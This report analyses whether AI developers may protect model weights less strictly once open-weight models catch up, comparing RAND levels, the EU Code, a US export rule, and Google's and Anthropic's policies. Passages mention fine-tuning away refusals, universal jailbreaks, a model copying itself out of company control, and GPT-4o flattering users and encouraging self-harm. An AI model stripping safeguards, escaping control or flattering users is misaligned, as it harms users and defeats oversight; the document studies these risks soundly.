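# Should AI developers protect their model weights less strictly once open-weight models have the same capabilities?

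## What weight security protects and what an open-weight release changes

Weight security is the measures that protect an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights from theft, leaks and tampering. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change the model. Most leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Several developers have committed to protecting their private weights more strictly as their models become more dangerous if misused. Open-weight models are also improving, and once one has the same dangerous abilities as a private model, stealing the private one seems to do less harm. Developers and regulators then have to decide whether the private model still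 needs the same protection.

### What a thief would get

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights are stored as a file, which can be terabytes in size for a leading model.

A model's weights hold the product of almost everything expensive in AI development. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, started from this point in *Securing AI Model Weights*, now a widely used reference, and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids these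 development costs but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which the weights themselves may reveal.

A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are stored in the weights, so further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, warns that someone with the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. Some developers use training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current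 protections within minutes.

Besides weights, AI developers have to protect the know-how behind better models, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to secure because they form one very large digital object. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, points to one certain leak of a leading model and a second that is debatable, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak could be undone.

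### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each class (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
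|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers running untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

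Higher security levels require different kinds of measures. At SL2 a company keeps its weights on central servers and never on employees' laptops. At SL3 even authorised staff can work with the weights only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult, because one of them may be the attacker. At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve customers.

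In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Work on it has since become more concrete. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and have a cap on how much data can leave electronically. The cap works because the weights are far larger than a model's written answers. At one megabit per second, for example, a terabyte would take about three months to get out. The standard also lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves, so somebody has to decide which models qualify.

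The evidence for the upper half of the scale is weaker than for the lower half. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's security at or just below SL3.

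### Capability thresholds and deployment safeguards

RAND's scale doesn't specify which level of security each model needs. Developers usually decide that with capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance or capability that trigger specific mitigation measures. Under this kind of if-then commitment, a developer names in advance a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and the security that a model with this ability must have. The developer then tests each new model and gives the stronger protection to any that crosses the threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks of this general kind in 2025. Most such commitments remain voluntary.

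A threshold in this plain form depends only on the developer's own model. If a competitor later publishes an equally dangerous model, the test result and the requirement stay the same. Relaxing the requirement takes an extra rule that considers what others have released, and some developers and regulators have already written such a rule.

Weight security is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. It also supports deployment safeguards, the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what customers can do with the model on the developer's own servers. These safeguards can't be relied on to prevent misuse of a stolen copy. Filters and monitoring are separate software, so they aren't included with the weights, and the refusals trained into the model can be removed.

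Weight security and safeguards against misuse overlap at one point. RAND's SL3 list includes limits on the number of queries from one set of credentials, because a competitor can imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Otherwise, a developer can adjust the two separately. For example, it could store an older model under lighter security and still refuse all requests for help with a weapon.

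### What a public release changes

When a private model turns out to be harmful, its developer can fix or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute points out that taking an open-weight model off the main hosting sites slows its spread and puts off casual users. Removal does not affect copies that people already have.

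The developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies. Users can turn off any filter that came with the download, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models whose safeguards were deliberately trained away are already circulating. They conclude that anyone can remove any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, and that defences can only make this take more work.

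Protection survives release better when a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found this filtering more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss. An open-weight model might do very well on general benchmarks and still know little about pathogens, so anyone comparing private and public models has to measure the open-weight level, meaning the highest ability found in any downloadable model, one domain at a time. They should also measure it after a determined effort to fine-tune the model for harm. OpenAI did something like this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its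 high-capability thresholds.

RAND excluded published models from its advice because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. That is clearly right about secrecy, although a company would still want to stop intruders from tampering with the copy that serves its customers. People who argue for relaxing security apply the same reasoning to weights that differ from the published ones but have similar capabilities, and the dispute is about whether it still holds in that case.

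### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. Let O stand for all the models anyone can download, m for the developer's private model, and R for the harm to expect from attackers who have a given set of models. The marginal risk of losing m to a thief is then

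R(O + m) − R(O).

If a model can do nothing dangerous that existing open-weight models cannot, the harm added by stealing it is close to zero, however large the model's absolute risk. The benefit of strict security is this added harm multiplied by the reduction in the chance of theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict measures cut that chance from 20 percent to 5 percent and that a theft would add 100 units of expected harm. The measures then prevent 15 units of expected harm. If a new open-weight model shrinks the added harm to 2 units, the same measures prevent 0.3 units and cost as much as before. The case for relaxing security relies on this drop in benefit.

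The result depends heavily on what O includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be measured in absolute amounts, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also finds the right baseline unclear. A company might count only its competitors' models or also its own, and it might include models it expects competitors to release soon. Counting expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

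Another objection is that the baseline for judging added risk rises with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging each model against existing ones could let total risk grow exponentially, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the same worry as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Ten successive releases that each add 5 percent to the existing risk raise the total by 63 percent, though each increase looks small on its own. This objection was made mainly about published models and applies less directly to theft. A stolen model raises the public baseline only if the thief passes it on and it can do something the public models cannot. The objection is strongest when a developer says open-weight models match its own but the match is only approximate.

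Approximate matches between open-weight and protected models are likely to be common. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those baselines.

### The question in three cases

Suppose a developer's model crosses a capability threshold at which the developer's policy requires SL3 for the weights. An open-weight model then crosses the same threshold. May the developer now protect its own weights less strictly than SL3 requires? Whether the developer should publish those weights and how firmly the model should refuse customers' requests are separate questions. The two models may not be equally capable, since the threshold is a minimum and one of them may be far above it.

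The answer could depend on how the private model compares with open-weight models. If it is at or below their level in every dangerous domain, a thief would gain no dangerous ability that a download does not offer, and the marginal risk from theft is near zero. Older models usually end up in this position as public models overtake them, and a company may still be running or storing them.

An open-weight model may instead match the private model in only one domain, such as biology, while remaining well behind at finding and exploiting software flaws. Thresholds apply to each domain separately, but the weights are a single file, so a company cannot protect the biology capabilities at SL2 and the hacking capabilities at SL3. The whole model must meet the strictest remaining requirement. Dropping the biology requirement therefore changes the model's security only if that requirement was stricter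 than all the others.

A private model may still be ahead in every domain after an open-weight model has crossed the threshold that first triggered the security requirement. Stealing the private model would then give the thief abilities that no downloadable model has, and the marginal risk is the harm those extra abilities make possible. This will normally be true of a leading developer's newest model, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

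## Rules that already tie weight security to open-weight models

The European Union and the United States have written rules under which a security or export requirement automatically stops applying once someone publishes a strong enough model. Leading developers decide for themselves whether to relax protection, and they differ on whether to keep a minimum level regardless of what others release. The wording matters most for a private model that only equals a public one or leads it in a single domain.

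### The European exemption

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the current threshold at 10²⁵ training operations.

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a developer must protect such a model well enough to make the risk from theft, leaks and unauthorised access acceptable. The developer first names the attackers that its measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers. The developer then takes measures such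 as keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption removes the whole commitment instead of lowering the standard, so the developer also escapes duties that have little to do with secrecy, such as checking training data for signs of tampering. The existence of a more capable downloadable model does not reduce the harm from sabotage, because the developer's customers would still be using the sabotaged model.

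The developer of an exempt model must still assess the model's risks and apply deployment safeguards. It must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, because the commitment on reporting incidents has no matching exemption. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a regulator could in principle still find an exempt model's security inadequate.

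The Code does not define "inferior" or give a test for it, which causes most of the difficulty. A model that trails one downloadable model in every respect is clearly exempt, but on the ordinary meaning of the word, a model that is exactly equal is not. Appendix 2 of the Code supports that reading. It lets developers skip some duties for a model that resembles one they have already found safe, provided its test scores are "lower than or equal to" those of the older model. The drafters therefore had wording for equality and did not use it in Commitment 6. Marginal risk gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, since stealing an exact equal adds no more danger than stealing a slightly worse model, but the strict wording does leave a little room for measurement error.

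It is less clear how the exemption applies to a model that leads in only one domain, because "capabilities" could mean overall ability or every capability that matters for systemic risk. A model that did worse on most tests but was the best available at breaking into computer systems would lose all its required protection under the first reading and keep it under the second. The second reading fits the Code better because, according to its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and its list of relevant capabilities has separate entries for offensive cyber ability, weapons, and automating AI research. But a developer could rely on a general benchmark score without contradicting the text of the exemption.

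A further problem is that the phrase "at least one model" can make the European rule stricter than marginal risk would justify. According to the Code's glossary, comparisons under Commitment 6 are between single model versions, so a developer cannot combine the strengths of several public models. Suppose open-weight model A is excellent at biology and poor at hacking, open-weight model B is the reverse, and a private model falls between them in both domains. Someone who stole the private model would gain almost nothing that A and B together do not already offer. But Commitment 6 would still apply in full, because the private model is better than A at hacking and better than B at biology, and so is inferior to neither.

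The single-version rule may also widen the exemption. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking and posts the result online, that version is itself a downloadable model, so it could exempt private models that the original release did not.

Appendix 2 compares models more carefully, one risk at a time. The developer must run benchmarks for general and risk-specific abilities, and the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the older one on any of them, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know about the older model. If the older model later stops counting as safe, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or meet its duties in full.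 Commitment 6 has none of these steps. Applying them to the security exemption would answer most of the questions that "inferior" leaves open, but not the one about combining several public models.

The developer initially judges whether its own model is exempt. It must send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these duties, and the report must justify any claim that a model resembles a safe one. The list of required contents doesn't include a justification for using the security exemption, so the AI Office might have to ask for one.

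The exemption also lasts only while its condition holds. If further training makes the private model more capable than the public one, Commitment 6 applies again immediately, with no six-month period to rebuild the security. Read literally, the commitment also applies again if the public model disappears from download sites, even though people keep their copies.

The exemption does not refer to capability thresholds, so a leading developer gains nothing when an open-weight model crosses one. Its newest model stays subject to the rules as long as it is better than every downloadable model. Older or weaker models that still count as posing systemic risk because of their training compute are the most likely to benefit. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, but they warned that the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold might cover hundreds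 of models within a few years. Many of those would probably be less capable than the best open-weight models.

### The American export threshold

The United States based its rule on a quantity that is easier to count. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls on the weights of advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The bureau wanted companies to store the most advanced American models abroad only under stringent security. The rule is no longer in effect, but no other rule has tied a requirement to open-weight models so mechanically.

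*The Parting Blow* (2025), a law firm's summary in National Law Review, describes how the control worked. A new export category, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including any later training. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would normally approve applications for a list of allies and partners and refuse the rest, and an exception covered many companies based in the listed countries.

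Open-weight models were outside the control because American export law does not apply to published technology. The bureau also left out any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If C is the number of operations used to train that published model, the effective threshold was

T = max(10²⁶, C).

Open-weight models did not affect the threshold as long as C stayed below 10²⁶. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise to that number. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ still would.

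Under a second formula, models that companies built on open weights stayed free of control unless the further training used more operations than the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and a quarter of C. In the example, a company could add up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Without this limit, a company could have trained a public model much further and exported the result as if it were already public.

Companies could classify their own models using official guidance, or ask the bureau to do it. A developer knows how many operations it used for its own model but may have to estimate the figure for someone else's published model.

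The larger weakness is that training operations are a poor guide to what a thief could do with a model. Training methods improve, so a model trained with fewer operations can be more capable than one trained with more. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary, describes the excluded closed models as "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, which need not be true. Under the formula, an inefficient public model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have excluded a newer and more capable closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. An open-weight developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data would have raised the threshold just as much as one that left it in. The formula also ignored differences between domains, so a closed model could lose its protection because of a public model that was trained with more operations but was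 far worse at hacking.

The threshold could only rise, since nobody can unpublish a model. Removing the whole rule was the only way to undo its effects, and the government soon moved to do so. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's official record of the rule (2025) now points to a planned rulemaking titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

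### Google's adjustable levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) leaves the comparison to the company's judgement. It recommends a security level for each of five capability thresholds, using numbers that correspond to RAND's scale.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging because some defences are hard to build, but the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
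| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make costlier security hard to justify |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society can defend itself in other ways |
| Speed up AI development well beyond its historical rate | 3 | A thief could advance faster to more dangerous models, though much of the speed-up would come from the systems built around the model |
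| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a round-the-clock response team. Google raised the three misuse thresholds to this level in version 3.1. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but does not commit to RAND's detailed lists of measures.

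The company may adjust a recommended level if its understanding of the risk changes. It gives the example of a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security, because stricter protection would add little benefit. A footnote applies this to the two thresholds for AI research, so even level 4 can be adjusted.

This wording is looser than the EU's. A model that equals a public one qualifies, and a model with a small lead might, since Google does not define a meaningful difference. A large lead in a dangerous domain should count as a meaningful difference. A model that had crossed both the biology and cyber thresholds would stay at level 2+ if open-weight models matched it only in biology. A model that had crossed one of the AI research thresholds would stay at level 3 or 4 even if open-weight models matched it in all three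 misuse domains.

Google does not relax weight security just because a public model has crossed the same threshold. In this respect, it treats security more cautiously than deployment safeguards. When Google judges whether a misuse safeguard is good enough, it may count in the safeguard's favour that another company's public model has reached the same threshold with weaker safeguards.

The clause is also broader than the argument for relaxing security once open-weight models catch up. "Publicly available" seems to include a competitor's closed model that customers can use only over the internet. Thieves might take that model's weights if the competitor guards them poorly, but until they do, the weights are not available to everyone. Stealing Google's model would then give the thief something no download offers, a copy without safeguards, so the marginal risk is not close to zero. One could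 reply that strict security at one company only sends the thief to the other. That is true if the thief can steal from the weaker company and would be equally happy with its model, so the argument is less certain than one based on weights that anyone can already download.

Google has a second way to accept lower security, which doesn't depend on a published model. Before developing a model further or deploying it, the company checks whether the weights have the recommended protection or whether their security is adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the security that others apply to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. A model more capable than every open-weight model could pass this test if an equally advanced competitor protected its own model no better. For a leading developer's newest model, this test is likely to matter more than the clause about public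 models. Applying it requires knowledge of competitors' security, much of which companies keep confidential for good reason.

The framework sets no minimum for an adjusted security level. Google decides whether to adjust a level through its own legal, compliance and safety reviews, and it has not committed to announcing when it lowers one. It can raise the level again in the same way, and it reviews the whole framework at least once a year. An adjustment might change little in practice, because Google expects its actual security to exceed the recommended levels in many cases.

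### Anthropic's minimum

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets minimum protections that do not depend on open-weight models. The company plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters on the model's conversations, checks on users exempted from the filters, and security for the weights. The company may change individual measures as long as the package remains at least as robust.

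The plan does not change if an open-weight model reaches the same ability with biological weapons. It applies whether Anthropic's model is behind the public one everywhere, level with it only in biology, or still ahead in every domain. Nobody has to measure the public model or decide what counts as inferior, but the company may spend money protecting an old model whose theft would add almost no danger.

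The minimum requires real security, though not a very high level of it. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 security. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights, and anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily and with a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and search its offices for listening devices. In May 2025 it said ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons risk depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a technique for defeating the safeguards on its service than from theft.

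Anthropic thinks the whole industry should probably have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for any model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its own firm plan for such a model is only protection at least as strong as ASL-3, because it won't commit unconditionally to the higher standard without knowing what competitors will do. Other companies' models could therefore have considerable influence on how far Anthropic goes beyond ASL-3.

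The policy puts conditions on that influence. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge a large absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar dangers, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in the report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

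The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. The trust can also demand an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers.

The approval rule covers decisions to go ahead with a model, so lowering the security of an existing model does not automatically trigger it. It would apply if, for example, Anthropic decided to release a model with ASL-3 security where it recommends SL4, mainly because equally dangerous models were already public. Dropping below ASL-3 would instead depart from the company's published plan. Anthropic would have to report the change, and it has promised to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly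 increasing risk. If an equivalent open-weight model existed, Anthropic could more easily argue that weaker security had not increased the risk, but weaker security would still conflict with its promise to keep protections equally robust.

Anthropic can rewrite that promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. The minimum is therefore best understood as a voluntary commitment that the company can change only in public. The company covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

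### How the designs differ in practice

| Rule | What is compared | Who judges | Is the change automatic? | What minimum remains? | Can protection return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice*, Commitment 6 | Capabilities of the private model and one downloadable model | The developer first, then the AI Office | Yes | None under this commitment | Yes, when the model is no longer inferior |
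| US export rule (defunct) | Training operations | The exporter, or the bureau on request | Yes | None under this rule | Only if further training takes the model above the threshold |
| Google | Capabilities and security of other companies' models | The company's internal reviewers | No | None stated | Yes, by a new decision |
| Anthropic | Nothing, for the ASL-3 minimum | The company's leadership, with the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No | ASL-3 for models above the weapons threshold | Not needed unless the company rewrites the policy |

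A hypothetical example shows how the four rules differ. Suppose a private model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the best open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶. The private model scores lower on general benchmarks and the same in biology, but it is much better at hacking. Both models are above the developers' thresholds for biological weapons, but only the private one is above the threshold for cyberattacks. Stealing it would give an attacker hacking abilities that no open-weight model has.

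Under the American formula, this model would need no licence. Under the European exemption, the result depends on how "inferior" is read. The model keeps its protection if the comparison covers each dangerous capability, but loses it if a general score is enough. Google would have reason to keep level 2+ because of the difference in hacking, although it could accept a lower level if competitors protected similar models no better. Anthropic would keep ASL-3 because of the model's ability in biology, regardless of the hacking results or the public model.

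Now suppose the private model loses its lead at hacking and is slightly worse than the public one in every domain. A thief would gain almost nothing from it. The European exemption would now clearly apply, and Google could lower the recommended level, but Anthropic's plan would still require ASL-3.

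## The case for relaxing

The case for relaxing weight security compares the cost of security with the marginal risk it removes. If security exists to prevent harm from theft, and a thief could use the best downloadable model anyway, then strict security prevents less harm with each better open-weight model, but its cost doesn't fall. Eventually the cost exceeds the benefit, and the developer could reduce risk more by spending the same money and staff time elsewhere.

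### The calculation

The yearly benefit of strict security is

B = (p_weak − p_strong) × (H_stolen − H_open).

Here p_weak and p_strong are the chances that someone steals the weights in a given year under weak and strong security. H_stolen is the expected harm from attackers who have the stolen model, and H_open is the expected harm if they have only the best downloadable one. H_stolen can't be lower than H_open, because a thief who steals an inferior model can still use the better download. Strict security is worth keeping while B exceeds its extra yearly cost.

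In a hypothetical case, strict security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 2 percent, and another company then releases an open-weight model almost as dangerous as the private one.

| Millions of dollars a year (invented) | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with the stolen model | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm with the best downloadable model | 200 | 1,900 |
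| Harm that a theft would add | 1,800 | 100 |
| Benefit of strict security (8 percent of the added harm) | 144 | 8 |
| Extra cost of strict security | 40 | 40 |

Strict security costs $40 million and prevents $144 million of expected harm before the open-weight model is released, but only $8 million afterwards. It breaks even when a theft would add $500 million of harm, so it stops being worth its cost well before the open-weight model has fully caught up.

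In this example, the open-weight release raises total expected harm from $236 million to $1,902 million even if the developer keeps strict security. Relaxing adds only $8 million more. The developer relaxes because its own security can no longer prevent much of the harm.

The result also depends on how sure the developer is that the models are equally capable. Strict security is still worth its cost if there is more than about a 24 percent chance that tests overstated the open-weight model's abilities and the old gap of $1,800 million remains.

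### Subtracting what a thief could do anyway

Tying security to expected harm is ordinary risk management. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in defining risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. On this view, risk also depends on a model's circumstances, so it can change even when the weights don't.

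Developers also have reasons to guard weights besides preventing misuse by thieves. Tampering remains a danger after an equally capable open-weight model is released, and Google also wants to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's control. Developers have commercial reasons too. The argument therefore supports dropping only measures justified solely by the harm thieves could do. Many measures serve more than one purpose. For example, requiring a second person to approve access to the weights hinders both theft and tampering.

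There is wide support for counting only the risk that a model adds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, held that a capability is dangerous only if access to it significantly increases risk compared with what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the same comparison in its definition of a capability threshold.

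The method works less well for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models and then how much they add, but notes that scenarios where people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. A thief might run a stolen model carelessly, and the model could have different flaws from the downloadable one even if both scored the same on every test of dangerous ability.

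Comparisons with other industries support both sides. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, although regulators watch those laboratories closely. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut safety because a competitor has killed more people. But a second unsafe airline endangers more passengers, whereas stealing a model that is no more capable than one anyone can download mostly lets an attacker do what they could already do. The aviation comparison is therefore a better argument against weakening product safety than against weakening protection from theft.

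A developer may still be responsible for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause cancer. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold every mine liable. A company that once protected a model strictly and then relaxed its protection would also find it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The formula leaves out this legal risk of relaxing.

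### Whether a free download sets the baseline

Companies that measure a model's risk relative to a baseline disagree about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice between fixed historical standards and the risk a new model adds. The case for relaxing depends on using the baseline that includes current models, because an open-weight release doesn't change a baseline fixed at 2023.

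Anthropic and Google have used both baselines, one to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and the other to decide how much protection it needs. Under the policy it adopted in May 2025, Anthropic compared a model with the online resources of 2023 to decide whether it had crossed the first weapons threshold, so that the company could see how much risk current models were creating. A separate clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google likewise defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, and considers other public models only when it decides how much protection to apply.

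Other companies have built a comparison with existing models into the threshold itself. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Microsoft took available open-weight models into account when it judged how much help its own model gave. Meta treated a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Under that wording, a private model that only equalled a downloadable one would never cross the threshold, so the company would never have to decide whether to relax its protections. Anthropic and Google's approach is better in this respect, because the company first has to recognise that the model is dangerous and then justify protecting it less.

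*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects the comparison with current models altogether, arguing that widely available models without adequate safeguards can already cause significant harm. Like the worry about a rising baseline, this objection applies more to publishing another such model than to preventing the theft of an equivalent one, since preventing the theft would not make the existing copies safer.

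Open-weight models are a more reliable baseline than a competitor's private model. Williams and colleagues argue that a company must establish that the other model is as capable, that its protections are weaker, and that lowering the company's own protections would not meaningfully raise total risk. Companies usually lack the information to do this for a competitor's private model. Anyone can test an open-weight model directly, and because its weights are already public, there is no protection against theft to assess.

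Showing that total risk would stay the same is harder. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say that attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. But they were considering all safeguards, including those on products, and a thief differs from an ordinary customer. Anyone skilled enough to steal guarded weights probably knows which models are free to download. Switching from a hosted service to an open-weight model can be difficult because the user has to supply the hardware, but a thief has to supply it for the stolen model too.

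An attacker might still combine models, using a stolen one for one step of a plan and a downloaded one for another, and do more harm than with either alone. Even a private model that is no better overall than open-weight models could supply a skill they lack. H_stolen should therefore include everything the thief could do with the stolen model and all the downloadable ones together.

Another worry is that every developer will excuse itself by pointing at the others. *marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risk-taking. If three developers each independently have an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent, and it would still be 96 percent if one developer stopped. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, although the danger would disappear if all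 three stopped. The same reasoning applies to companies that guard similar private models badly, because they could all improve their security together. It does not apply to published weights, because no agreement among the remaining developers could take back the copies. This is the best reason for treating an open release differently from a competitor's poor security.

### Threats that need many users

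Anthropic gave a different reason for limiting weight security when it changed its ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

The weapons threat depended on many people having access to a model without working safeguards. A universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to provide that access. The company concluded that the relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly change the risk.

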